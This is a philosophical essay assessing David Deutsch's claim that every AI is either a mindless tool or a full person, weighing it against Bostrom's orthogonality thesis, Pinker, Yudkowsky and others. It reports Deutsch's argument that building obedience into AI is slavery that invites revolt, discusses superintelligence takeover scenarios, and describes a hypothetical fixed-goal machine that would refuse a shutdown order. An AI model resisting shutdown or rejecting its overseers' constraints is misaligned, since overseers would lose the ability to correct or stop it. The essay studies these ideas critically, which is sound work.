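# The claim that AI systems are either mindless tools or full persons

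## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The dichotomy is the claim, made in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence, that every AI system is either a tool or a person, with no dangerous third kind. Its best-known defender is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computation. He bases it on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look hard for errors in them. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a machine that would be neither tool nor person, one far more capable than its makers, with aims that nobody chose for it and that no argument could change. Deutsch thinks such a machine would have to combine the inventiveness of a person with the blind obedience of a program, which he considers incompatible.

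Deutsch does not set the position out in numbered steps, but his books, essays and interviews since 2011 come to something like this:

1. A system either has creativity, in Deutsch's sense of the word, or lacks it.
2. If it lacks creativity, it is a tool, and people, who can create knowledge, can cope with it as they cope with other tools.
3. If it has creativity, it is a person, who can criticise its own aims and with whom others can reason.
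4. So AI brings no danger of a new kind.

The conclusion follows if the premises are right. Much of the difficulty is in the words, because Deutsch gives several of them his own meanings.

### The words in the argument

Explanatory knowledge is an account of how or why something is so, as opposed to a rule or habit that merely works. Deutsch uses "knowledge" more broadly. He told the writer Sam Harris, in Harris's podcast *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), that the pattern of base pairs in a gene is knowledge because it is useful information that tends to keep itself in existence. In that sense, a gene that helps build a wing contains knowledge of flight but no explanation of it.

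Deutsch defines creativity as the ability to produce new explanatory knowledge by guessing and criticising guesses. A child uses this ability when she works out why her father is gathering dry sticks, but a program may compose a new tune without it. A universal explainer is a system that, given time and memory, can understand anything that anyone can explain. Deutsch calls any universal explainer, biological or artificial, a "person". A tool is a system that does what its makers or users set it to do, so its dangers come from misuse or malfunction.

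Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, causes the most confusion, because two camps use the term differently. Most people in the field mean a system that matches humans across most tasks. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, uses a stricter standard, the full cognitive range of the human brain, and expects to see it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. For Deutsch, an AGI is an artificial person. In Deutsch and Siskin's Cambridge talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises, Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent. The two camps disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the term means. A system could do nearly every job as well as people do and still, in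 Deutsch's view, create no explanations, in which case he would count it as a tool.

(His own usage has shifted as well. When he told Harris that "AIs" are people, he meant artificial persons, and he was not talking about chess programs. In his later writing "AI" means the programs that are not people.)

The physicist Adam Brown, in a debate reported by The Decoder, described a language model as a deep neural network that learns to predict the next token. A token is a word or part of a word. An AI agent, in the form that matters most today, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or fails. Deutsch worked out the dichotomy before agents of this kind existed, and the obvious question is whether they are tools, persons or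 neither.

### How Deutsch arrived at it

The foundations are in Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which treats progress in every field as a search for good explanations. Premise 2 depends on another dichotomy in the book, which he calls "momentous": either the laws of nature forbid a given change in the world, or people can bring it about once they have the right knowledge. He argues that there is no third possibility, because if something stayed impossible even with complete knowledge, that would be a regularity in nature, and so itself a law.

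On this view, a dangerous machine that creates no knowledge is a problem that people can solve by finding things out. The machine can't do the same, so people's advantage grows for as long as the contest lasts. But the contest may end before they find a solution. Deutsch's principle implies that the necessary knowledge is possible, but not that anyone will find it in time. Near the start of his conversation with Harris, Deutsch himself warns that nothing is guaranteed, including the survival of civilisation, and says we are assured only that we *can* survive.

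A year after the book, Deutsch addressed AI directly in *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay in Aeon magazine. As io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarised it, he opened by complaining that six decades of research had produced virtually no progress, although the laws of physics imply that AI must be possible. (The implication rests on the universality of computation, the principle that one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can.) He argued that researchers had mistaken the sort of thing they were looking for. In his view, what sets human brains apart is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities", and programmers cannot specify it the way they specify everything else a program does.

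His example is dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. A programmer can specify the right outputs of a temperature converter before writing it, but she can't do the same for a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, because to list the acceptable explanations she would have to come up with them herself.

As it stands, this proves less than Deutsch needs, because people can often specify a test for an answer without having the answer. A locksmith, for example, knows that the right key is the one that turns. In a later essay, Deutsch replies with Popper's view that there is no criterion of truth, least of all for explanations, so no programmer could write the test down. That is a substantial philosophical thesis, and premise 1 depends on it more than the dark matter example suggests. If good explanations do have signs that a program can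 check, even imperfect ones, then engineers might be able to close the gap between ordinary programming and creativity gradually.

In the conversation with Harris, Deutsch discussed whether AIs would be dangerous. (The transcript is dated August 2016, but Deutsch mentions that it is December, so they spoke in 2015 at the latest.) Harris had been reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the fear of a machine that improves itself beyond human control. Deutsch answered that artificial persons would start out in our culture, as children do, and that "the problem of AIs is the problem of humans". He compared the fear that they will escape our control to parents' fear of wayward teenagers. He also called the idea that they would be more dangerous than humans "racist". The word is provocative, but it follows from his definitions. If being a person is what matters,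 it is prejudiced to rank one group of persons as more dangerous because of what they are made of.

### "Beyond Reward and Punishment"

The fullest statement of the claim is Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, written for a collection edited by John Brockman. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. He follows Popper in holding that there is only one basic way to do this, creative conjecture interleaved with creative criticism. He concludes that anything that thinks, whatever it is made of, thinks in fundamentally the way we do, and that to understand it we will need the concepts we already use for one another, such as culture, disobedience and morality. He therefore calls all thinking beings people.

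He argues that today's AI is moving in the opposite direction. Since Alan Turing sketched a chess program in 1948, every improvement in chess engines has come from confining the search more tightly to lines of play that are likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI would have no fixed goal to confine it, because it would create and revise its objectives as it does its other ideas. He concludes that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and that the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". Making an AGI would be more like raising a child, and a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would harm it as it harms children.

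If artificial persons are people, Deutsch argues, then law, upbringing, and a society that its members have reasons to value protect us from them just as they protect us from each other. Courts could fine an AGI that commits crimes, which would cut its access to hardware. He thinks we avoid the robot apocalypse by giving AGIs full "human" rights and full membership of the culture. He regards attempts to build in obedience as slavery, which would sooner or later lead to revolt.

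If he is right, the safety researchers not only worry too much, but some of their proposals would cause the thing they fear. If he is wrong, and the first very capable systems are not people in his sense, then giving them rights and lifting their constraints would remove the main protections that anybody has. Acting on either view would be dangerous if that view is wrong, so it is unusually important to know whether the premises are true.

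### What he does not deny

Deutsch writes in the 2019 essay that "AGIs could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are," and he expects that there will be AGI criminals and AGI enemies of civilisation. He had told Harris that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". A reader who accepts every premise of the dichotomy therefore still has reason to worry about extinction, and has reason to look for the danger among the causes of past human catastrophes.

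He also rejects the idea that better hardware would make artificial persons more dangerous than human ones, because he says the same hardware will speed up human thought. That is a prediction about the order in which technologies arrive, and it could be wrong even if everything he says about creativity is correct.

The most important qualification came when Harris asked whether some deep principle rules out our building a powerful machine with a monstrous aim. Deutsch said no. Our culture has mechanisms for correcting errors, but "they're not perfect, and it could happen", as comparable things have happened before. Harris then pointed out that Deutsch was making one claim about what must be true, concerning the nature of computation, and a much weaker one about what sensible people will probably do. Deutsch agreed, and described the second as a claim about what is available to us "if we play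 our cards right". So the reassuring half of the position, that we can bring up artificial persons well, is a hope with reasons behind it. It is less certain than the universality argument, though people who repeat the position tend to treat the two as equally certain.

Nothing in Deutsch's more recent appearances suggests that he has changed his mind. He discussed the limits of language models in Tanett's *AGI (with David Deutsch)* (2023). The host of another podcast, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, is puzzled by his view that AGIs will pose "no greater risk than humans" and raises the obvious objections about whether starting values matter, whether AGIs might turn out to be bad at morality, and what to make of Hitler. Responding to a test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Deutsch said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", according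 to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. On 30 July 2026 he led a discussion titled "Limitations of the LLM [large language model] Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series. The title suggests that he still regards current systems as tools.

### Other versions

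Several writers have taken up the argument, though they don't all defend the same claim. Alan Forrester, a blogger who writes about Popper and Deutsch, responds to Bostrom's book chapter by chapter in *Notes on "Superintelligence" by Nick Bostrom* (2016). Bostrom imagines a superintelligence taking over the world with advanced technology, such as machines that build things atom by atom. Forrester answers that if such technology becomes available, markets will improve it and make it cheaper until everyone can use it, leaving the superintelligence without a great advantage. This reply is stronger than Deutsch's argument in one respect, because it needs no theory of persons. It would apply equally to a mindless optimiser and an artificial Einstein, so it could be right even if the dichotomy is false. But it depends on the technology spreading before anyone uses it to take over. Technology that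 reaches everyone within ten years doesn't protect them from whoever has it in the first month, and some technologies favour the attacker even after everyone owns them.

Unlike Deutsch, Forrester also grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI could really want to maximise paperclip production. He says that even this AI would have to learn the best available ways of making things, including free markets and critical discussion, and so would not turn people into paperclips. This makes his case harder to rebut than Deutsch's, but it depends on the belief that cooperation is always more beneficial than conquest, however large the difference in power.

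He also relies heavily on another of Popper's arguments, that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge because predicting a discovery would require having already made it. Forrester dismisses most of Bostrom's scenarios as "prophecy" on this ground. Brett Hall, whose podcast explains Deutsch's books, has made the same argument at length against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. The argument is a fair objection to confident timetables, but it doesn't support premise 4. It applies equally to confident forecasts of safety, since we can't know that the discoveries we need will come first.

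Some followers of Deutsch and Hall claim more than Deutsch told Harris. They hold that moral progress goes together with intellectual progress, so a mind that truly surpassed ours would also surpass us in ethics. To them, a being that mastered physics but could not see what is wrong with murder makes no sense. If this were true, it would close the gap that Harris found, since bad outcomes would be unlikely in principle. But it is also much easier to attack, because some clever people are wicked. *AGI isn't close*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise combines Popper and Deutsch and concludes that all the fear about AGI is unnecessary, though Deutsch himself calls one fear, that we may fail to keep civilisation stable, "very rational".

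A similar argument shows how much this one depends on its third premise. *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!* is a debate between the podcaster Liron Shapira and an enthusiast for rapid AI development who goes by Lumpenspace. Lumpenspace insists that a superintelligence "will not have boring goals" and so will never fill the universe with paperclips. Deutsch could agree with that, but Lumpenspace denies that greater intelligence leads towards morality. He puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30%, and he doesn't mind. Premise 3 combines the ability to revise one's aims with the ability to listen to other people's reasons. Lumpenspace accepts something like the first, but doesn't conclude from it that humanity is safe.

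### Two assumptions

The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that creativity has no degrees. As a matter of logic, premise 1 is uncontroversial, since anything either has a given property or lacks it. But it supports the argument only if no system can have *part* of what people have. A system that did might invent new means with great ingenuity but be unable to question its ends, or it might explain things brilliantly in computer security and nowhere else. It could be resourceful enough to get round our precautions and too limited to be open to persuasion, so neither premise 2 nor premise 3 would offer any reassurance. Deutsch rules this case out by appeal to universality.

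The other assumption, made in premises 2 and 3, is that the kind of threat a system poses depends only on whether it creates explanations, and that speed, numbers, skill at planning and persistence in an aim can change only the size of the threat. But many things that lack creativity, such as wolves and the smallpox virus, are not tools, because nobody set them to do what they do. Deutsch can answer, correctly, that people dealt with wolves and smallpox by creating knowledge, though for most of history smallpox killed people who had the capacity to understand it and had not yet done so.

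Deutsch's own account of prehistory contains a more awkward case. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, human cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that adults "had in effect been reduced to AIs", repeating inherited skills and inventing nothing. Yet he also notes that these people outclassed every other large animal and rapidly became the top predator. He would say that the other animals lost because they, unlike humans, could not create knowledge at all, and perhaps that is the whole difference. But these people were creating hardly any either, and the knowledge they already had was enough to win.

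## Are there no degrees between a program and a person?

Deutsch's case against partial persons comes from the theory of computation. Computers are universal in a precise sense, and he thinks brains are too, so he concludes that people can understand anything an artificial mind can. The argument has four steps:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Brains are universal computers.
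3. So minds differ only in speed, memory and the knowledge they hold.
4. So a system has the power to explain wholly or not at all.

Step 1 is a theorem, and step 2 is well supported. Step 3 follows from step 2 but settles less than it seems to. The first premise of the dichotomy depends on step 4, which is a conjecture.

### What the theorems cover

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. He proved that one such machine, given a description of any other, can do whatever the other does. This is why a phone can become a calculator or a chess player without new parts. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church also proposed the broader idea, now called the Church–Turing thesis, that a machine of this kind can carry out every step-by-step procedure. It isn't a theorem, because "procedure" is an informal idea.

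Deutsch's version is a claim about physics, that a universal computer can simulate any physical object as closely as you like, given enough time and memory. *Creative blocks* says this was a guess until the 1980s, "when I proved it using the quantum theory of computation". *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes that line with some amusement. But the proof covers only objects that obey quantum theory, and in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *David Deutsch* (2022), Deutsch says that "we know that quantum theory is false" and that another theory will replace it. It would be surprising if the replacement let brains do something no computer could, but the theorem still depends on a physical assumption.

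Step 2 combines two claims. The first is that a computer can simulate a brain, which follows from Deutsch's result and means that artificial minds are possible. The second is that a brain can do anything a computer can, which he needs to show that people can keep up with artificial minds. The second claim is true in a sense, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a Turing machine's rules. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, objects that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, and that people have neither property. The point about memory is weak by itself, because no laptop has infinite memory either. The point about programs is stronger, because we can't wipe a brain and reload it, so some inborn structure might limit us permanently. Working through a program on paper is also not the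 same as thinking with it.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might grasp things beyond quantum mechanics that we never could, much as we grasp things that apes can't. Deutsch answered this worry about inborn structure by telling Patel that any special piece of brain, whether for mathematical insight or love, communicates with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. He argued that an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person born without the capacity for love could acquire it from an implant.

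This is a good argument that no barrier between minds has to be permanent, but it is about what a mind could do after being altered. Deutsch himself told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to try. If being alterable in this way made something a universal explainer, apes would already qualify. So the category has to depend on the program a brain is running now.

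That makes step 3 much less informative. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch pointed out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Setting aside inputs and outputs, he said, it differs from a brain only in speed, memory and knowledge, including the knowledge in its program. Yet the chip produces no explanations, so whatever makes something a person must be in the program, and no theorem about universal computers divides programs into two kinds. Deutsch more or less grants this when he tells Pinker that a bare universal machine would mainly lack knowledge, but knowledge usually comes in degrees.

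### The jump from computing to explaining

Some admirers of Deutsch miss the gap between computing something and explaining it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a mostly sympathetic essay, derives the idea of universal explainers directly from the Church–Turing thesis: "Reality can be computed and therefore explained." But a computer can simulate a storm without containing any account of why storms form. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with an endless notebook he could calculate an absurdly large number by rote, and that this would have little to do with understanding the result.

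Deutsch himself gives better reasons, including an analogy with what he calls the jump to universality. Roman numerals need ever more symbols as numbers grow, but a small change, making a digit's value depend on its position, lets ten digits represent any whole number. Computers made a similar jump. Half a century ago a washing machine had custom electronics that could run only a washing machine, but universal chips then became so cheap that it made more sense to program one. Deutsch thinks explanation makes the same kind of jump, so that a mind that can guess and criticise at all can understand anything that can be explained.

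He also argues that the alternatives are bad explanations. He told Patel that the solubility of all interesting problems is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that anyone who claims a limit must explain why it exists. Mathematicians did this when they proved that some propositions are undecidable. "It may be too hard for our brains" comes with no such explanation, and one could say it about anything. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* compares something that affects us but that we can never understand to Zeus. The essay adds that if any knowledge were beyond our reach, all of it would be, since the things we couldn't understand would affect the things we could. That goes too far, because astronomers predicted eclipses very well for two centuries before anyone had heard of relativity.

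Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand everything explicable, it would follow only that no system can understand more than we can. There might still be systems below us that can explain some things and not others, and premise 1 has to rule them out. His own analogy suggests that such systems could exist. Roman numerals are not universal, but they can represent a great many numbers, and the custom circuit ran the washing machine as well as the chip did. Deutsch told Pinker that a machine barred from some region of ideas would eventually hit a brick wall. Perhaps it would, but it could be brilliant within its limits for a long time before that happened.

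Deutsch makes another argument, from biology, in the abridged *Creative blocks* that the Oxford Martin School published in 2012. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he argues, so the information behind that ability must be somewhere in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that we may be only one idea away from creating artificial persons. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* points out a problem with this inference. If intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the missing one may be small, but it would be useless without the others. Creativity would then be made of separate parts, and an engineer might build a machine with a different three of the four. Another commenter there doubts that the ability to create things is what separates humans from chimpanzees. He recalls that chimpanzees have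 invented spears for hunting bush babies, but says their inventions don't seem to last the way human ones do.

### A thousand trillion steps

Deutsch always adds "apart from speed and memory", and that exception can cover a very large difference. If a proof took 10^15 elementary operations to check, a person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years, or roughly 400,000 lifetimes. A machine doing 10^15 operations a second would need one second, but by Deutsch's standard the person and the machine have the same repertoire.

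He admitted to Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argued that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, "then we can use that very computer or that very technology" to speed up our own thinking.

If a computer confirms in a second that a proof of 10^15 steps is valid, I have learned that it's valid, but I haven't understood it. If the steps can be done separately, eight billion people could finish them in about a day and a half, but none of them would understand the proof either. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that Einstein could read what he had written and keep the important points in his head. Nobody could do that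 with 10^15 steps, unless the proof has a short summary that conveys why it works.

The alternative is to connect the hardware to the brain, so that it becomes part of the person's thinking. The same commenter accepts that if engineers did this slowly and seamlessly, his future self could come to understand anything. But that self might not be able to explain it to him now, just as he couldn't have explained to his kindergarten self how semiconductor physics uses group theory.

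Deutsch's reply concedes that people as they are now can't match every possible mind. They could if they had access to the same machines and somebody invented a way of thinking with those machines instead of merely consulting them. Until then, persons can differ greatly in what they can do. Deutsch describes such differences among humans in the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, where he writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm if he turns to evil. Even if the line between persons and everything else is perfectly sharp, knowing that someone is a person may reveal very little about how much they can do.

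### Readers, cats and wolves

Patel looked for borderline cases between a program and a person, starting with people. By his figures, 21–24% of Americans score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which means they can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing, and suggested that if not, the theory of universal explainers fails.

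Deutsch answered that too many people are unable to read a licence for the cause to be a hardware defect, so it must be software. He said Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to migrate to an alien place, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch argued that people who can't read a licence could also learn if their circumstances gave them reason to, though they would have to learn a whole culture as well as a skill. He allowed that brain damage can put someone below the threshold, and that near the borderline "there's not that much difference" between the two cases.

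Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up apart have a correlation of 0.8. That looks more like the effect of hardware than of choice. Deutsch replied that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that the twins share and researchers haven't identified. Patel rightly found it odd that parents everywhere could pick up on a trait that no researcher had noticed. When Walker asked whether the heritability of behaviour would limit universal explainers, Deutsch said, "It would if it was true."

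He may have conceded more than he needed to. As Pinker explained in the same conversation, heritability measures how far differences among people in a group are associated with genetic differences, and it doesn't explain how any one person came to have a new idea. People could inherit differences in speed, memory or taste for abstract problems and all still be universal explainers. The literacy case therefore doesn't refute Deutsch, but it does show that his "could" may mean little in practice, because millions of people may have an unlimited capacity to understand and never get to use it on what matters.

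Patel's example of a cat opening a door is a better test. The cat wants to get through, so it climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, which opens the door. It has never seen another cat do this. Patel called this a classic cycle of conjecture and refutation, and said that if creativity can have limits in a cat, human creativity may have limits too.

Deutsch denied that the cat was creative at all and compared it to a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest. The wolf has never seen that pattern of trees, yet it avoids each one and works out how to catch the rabbit. Its genes contain an enormously sophisticated program that turns unfamiliar input into suitable behaviour, and the program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. The cat's leap could come from a program for jumping onto branches. A dog stuck in a bush only shakes itself, because it has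 no concept of briefly making things worse to get out. People sitting around a campfire telling a story about a wolf use less sophisticated programming than the wolf does, but they are being creative.

The remark about the next wolf is not a good test of creativity. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch says that we lose nothing by assuming an artificial person's program is deterministic, and such a person would also do the same thing twice if the circumstances, including its own state, were exactly the same. He presumably means that the wolf's knowledge came from its genes, whereas a person creates new knowledge during her life. That distinction is real but hard to apply to the cat, which inherited a skill and found a new use for it. Refusing to count any new use of old knowledge as creative would exclude much of human invention, while counting some of them would mean that creativity comes in degrees.

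Deutsch is right to draw an important distinction between competence and creativity, since a very competent animal may explain nothing. But this makes his position less comforting, because it means a system without creativity can still skilfully pursue a target through surroundings that neither it nor its ancestors ever encountered.

### Could anything count against it?

*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, an essay that came out of an argument with Hall in YouTube comments, applies Popper's criterion of falsifiability to a claim made by two of his followers. Popper held that a scientific theory must forbid something, so that an observation could show it to be wrong. The essay asks what observation could show that "universal explainer" is not a real category. If a machine produced what looked like good explanations in every field, Deutsch could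 always call it mimicry. Hall replied that scientific claims should be falsifiable but philosophical ones needn't be. The essay answers that the claim about universal explainers predicts what physical systems can and can't do, so calling it philosophy doesn't exempt it from the requirement.

Hall has a point, since Popperians think people can criticise philosophical ideas by argument as well as by experiment. But the dichotomy is supposed to reassure us about machines that engineers will build. If no observation could reveal a partial explainer, engineers who built one could not find out by observing it.

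Axio, in *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025), rejects the threshold and puts minds on a continuum. Chess engines are at one end, humans are further along, very general but biologically constrained, and the true universal explainer is an ideal that no finite system reaches. Axio also objects to the idea that specialised abilities "round down to zero" beside a universal explainer's, because a machine that outdoes doctors at diagnosis will still be useful after artificial persons arrive. The second objection is stronger. Human finitude alone doesn't prove a continuum, since every computer is finite and there is still a sharp difference between a universal chip and a custom circuit. But specialised abilities do matter, both because they are useful and because they can cause harm.

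The trouble exists inside the Popperian camp too. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* finds most of the worldview persuasive but can't easily fit the findings of behavioural genetics into it. Deutsch himself can sound as if he believes in degrees of personhood. "For most of our species' history," he writes in the 2019 essay, "our ancestors were barely people." He attributes this to cultures that had crippled minds of full potential. But he says our ancestors were barely people both before and after their mental potential became fully human, which implies that they were already thinking, in his strict sense of creating explanations, before it did. He may mean only that they had less memory, but even that is odd in a theory that allows no intermediate stage between a program and a person.

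### Three properties instead of one

Even if all these objections fail and creativity is all or nothing, there would still be more than two kinds of system, because other properties also affect what a system does. One is intelligence, in the sense of an ability to solve a broad range of problems. Another is agency, which here means acting to bring about or preserve some state of affairs without waiting to be given a task. A pocket calculator solves a narrow range of problems and has no agency, while an amoeba has some agency, since it follows chemical traces to find food, but almost no intelligence.

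In his Cambridge talk, Deutsch called AI "the opposite of AGI", as if all systems fell on a single scale. But three properties allow eight combinations even if each is simply present or absent, and intelligence and agency come in degrees.

| Intelligence | Agency | Creativity | Example | Place in the dichotomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pocket calculator | Tool |
| Yes | No | No | A language model that only answers questions | Tool |
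| No | Yes | No | Amoeba | **Left out** |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wolf, on Deutsch's account | **Left out** |
| No | Yes | Yes | Infant, if infants form explanations | Person |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Human adult | Person |
| Yes | No | Yes | None known | **Left out**, except by definition |
| No | No | Yes | None known, and perhaps impossible | **Left out**, except by definition |

The entry for infants is uncertain. When Walker asked whether children form explanations from birth, Pinker said "pretty close" and Deutsch said "Don't ask me."

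The wolf matters most because it is neither a person nor a tool. A robot wolf would be a tool if it had the aims its makers chose. If it had picked up other aims while being built, it would be neither, like the living wolf. Deutsch could save the dichotomy by calling everything that isn't a person a tool. Premise 1 would then be true by definition, but premise 2 would lose much of its appeal, since tools seem manageable largely because they do what somebody set them to do.

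The last two rows raise a different problem. Deutsch would have to call a creative system with no aims a person, since it could explain things. But the reassurance in premise 3 is that persons can criticise their own aims, and this one would have none. Its safety would depend on who was asking it questions, just as a tool's safety depends on its user. Deutsch denies that such a system could exist, because he thinks creativity brings its own aims. He may be right, but the theory of universal computers doesn't imply it.

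## Can a creative system have a fixed goal?

Deutsch thinks that anything able to create explanations can also revise its aims. If so, nobody could build a machine that is as inventive as a scientist but has a goal it will never give up. If he is wrong, the third premise of the dichotomy fails, because a system could be creative in his full sense and still be closed to argument about its purpose.

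### Uranium in 1900

Deutsch made his main argument for this in the conversation with Pinker that Walker hosted. He had predicted that artificial persons would revolt if we made them work for us, and Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Like the philosopher David Hume, Pinker treats what a system wants as separate from what it knows, so he saw no reason engineers couldn't build one that was happy to serve. Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call such a system general, and that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient."

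Deutsch asked Pinker to imagine someone in 1900 trying to say what knowledge the world would need to produce all the electricity it wanted in 2000. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that it involved a lot of energy, but nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom. A machine from 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch added that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and crossword-solving. Nobody can list in advance the ideas that a problem will require, so a designer who bars a machine from some ideas to keep it safe will eventually bar it from a solution. The machine might make small advances first, but Deutsch thinks these always reach a dead end.

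Pinker agreed that the machine would need unlimited access to ideas, but asked, "why would it need no constraints on goals?" He argued that a machine could be free to think about anything and still work only on the cure or melody that people had requested. It wouldn't want to get up and walk around unless somebody had given it that desire. He used "goal" to mean only a state that a system works to bring about, as a thermostat does.

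Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative, and that a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals. In 1900 it would have to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy. To decide, it would need values, and it would have to be able to change them. Otherwise it would reach another dead end once it had explored everything its original morality allowed.

Part of this dispute is only about words. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI*, a podcast transcript, Harris put a version of Deutsch's view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the dangers of advanced AI at the institute. Yudkowsky objected to settling the matter by definition. If men are mortal by definition and Socrates lives for a thousand years, we can say that Socrates isn't a man, but he will still be alive. Likewise, declining to call a machine "general" or "creative" doesn't change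 what it does. The uranium argument is better because it is about what a constrained machine could achieve.

### The same machine with one criterion

Suppose a machine in 1900 can consider any idea but ranks its plans by how much electricity they will produce by 2000. It has money for one of three projects. It expects better steam engines to add 100 units of electricity and solar power to add 30. The third project is to find out why uranium gives off rays. The machine gives this project a 1% chance of revealing a source worth 50,000 units and a 99% chance of leading nowhere. The expected gain is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 units, so the machine studies uranium.

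It can do this without knowing about nuclear fission, which physicists didn't discover until 1938. It only has to notice that uranium gives off energy nobody can explain, and that this energy might turn out to be useful.

Deutsch would reject the numbers. He told Pinker that probabilities make sense for random physical processes but not for facts we don't know yet. But the example works without the numbers. The machine could choose its research as physicists do, by arguing over which puzzles look promising, and it could improve how it argues when the results were poor. It would need the criterion only to compare what its plans would deliver.

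| What the machine starts with | Does it change? |
|---|---|
| The theory that atoms never split | Yes, when experiments refute it |
| The subgoal of building better steam engines | Yes, when uranium promises more electricity |
| The rule for choosing which puzzles to study | Yes, when another rule leads to more useful discoveries |
| The final goal of producing the most electricity by 2000 | No |

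Steam and sunlight, Deutsch's example of conflicting goals, are different means to the same goal, so a single criterion can settle the choice between them. The criterion also doesn't lead to the kind of dead end he described. The machine would reach one only if it ran out of ways to make more electricity, and the fixed goal doesn't rule out any of them.

Conflicts between goals are harder. If the machine should make electricity both cheap and clean, it needs a rule for how much pollution to accept for a lower price. A designer could fix that rule in advance, but people rarely have one in mind, and their wishes change. The goal in Deutsch's story was as much electricity "as we want", and what people wanted from a power station in 2000 was very different from what they wanted in 1900. So he has a good argument that a machine can't serve people well for a century if it sticks to its first instructions.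 But the argument doesn't apply to a machine that maximises output regardless of what anybody wants.

That machine wouldn't be obedient either. If its makers told it in 1986 to shut down its reactors, it would have no reason to comply unless doing so meant more electricity in the end. Deutsch may therefore be right that creativity and obedience are incompatible. But this doesn't show that a creative system will revise its aims, since a fixed aim can itself cause a system to disobey people.

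Deutsch could also reply with an argument from his 2019 essay, that nobody could prove from an artificial person's initial state what it will never think. A machine that can consider any idea can consider the idea that making electricity is pointless. That seems right, and it means that no designer could guarantee the goal would last. But nobody could guarantee that the machine would give up the goal either, because it could consider the idea without adopting it. Whether it adopts the idea depends on the standard it uses to judge.

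### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the best-known argument that a highly intelligent system could keep a pointless goal. His orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible mind.

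In his orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about what is possible in principle and doesn't imply that engineers could easily install a goal of their choice.

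Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging to have all his operations on Tuesdays. Even if a goal is irrational in some richer sense, a system might be superb at planning without being rational in that sense.

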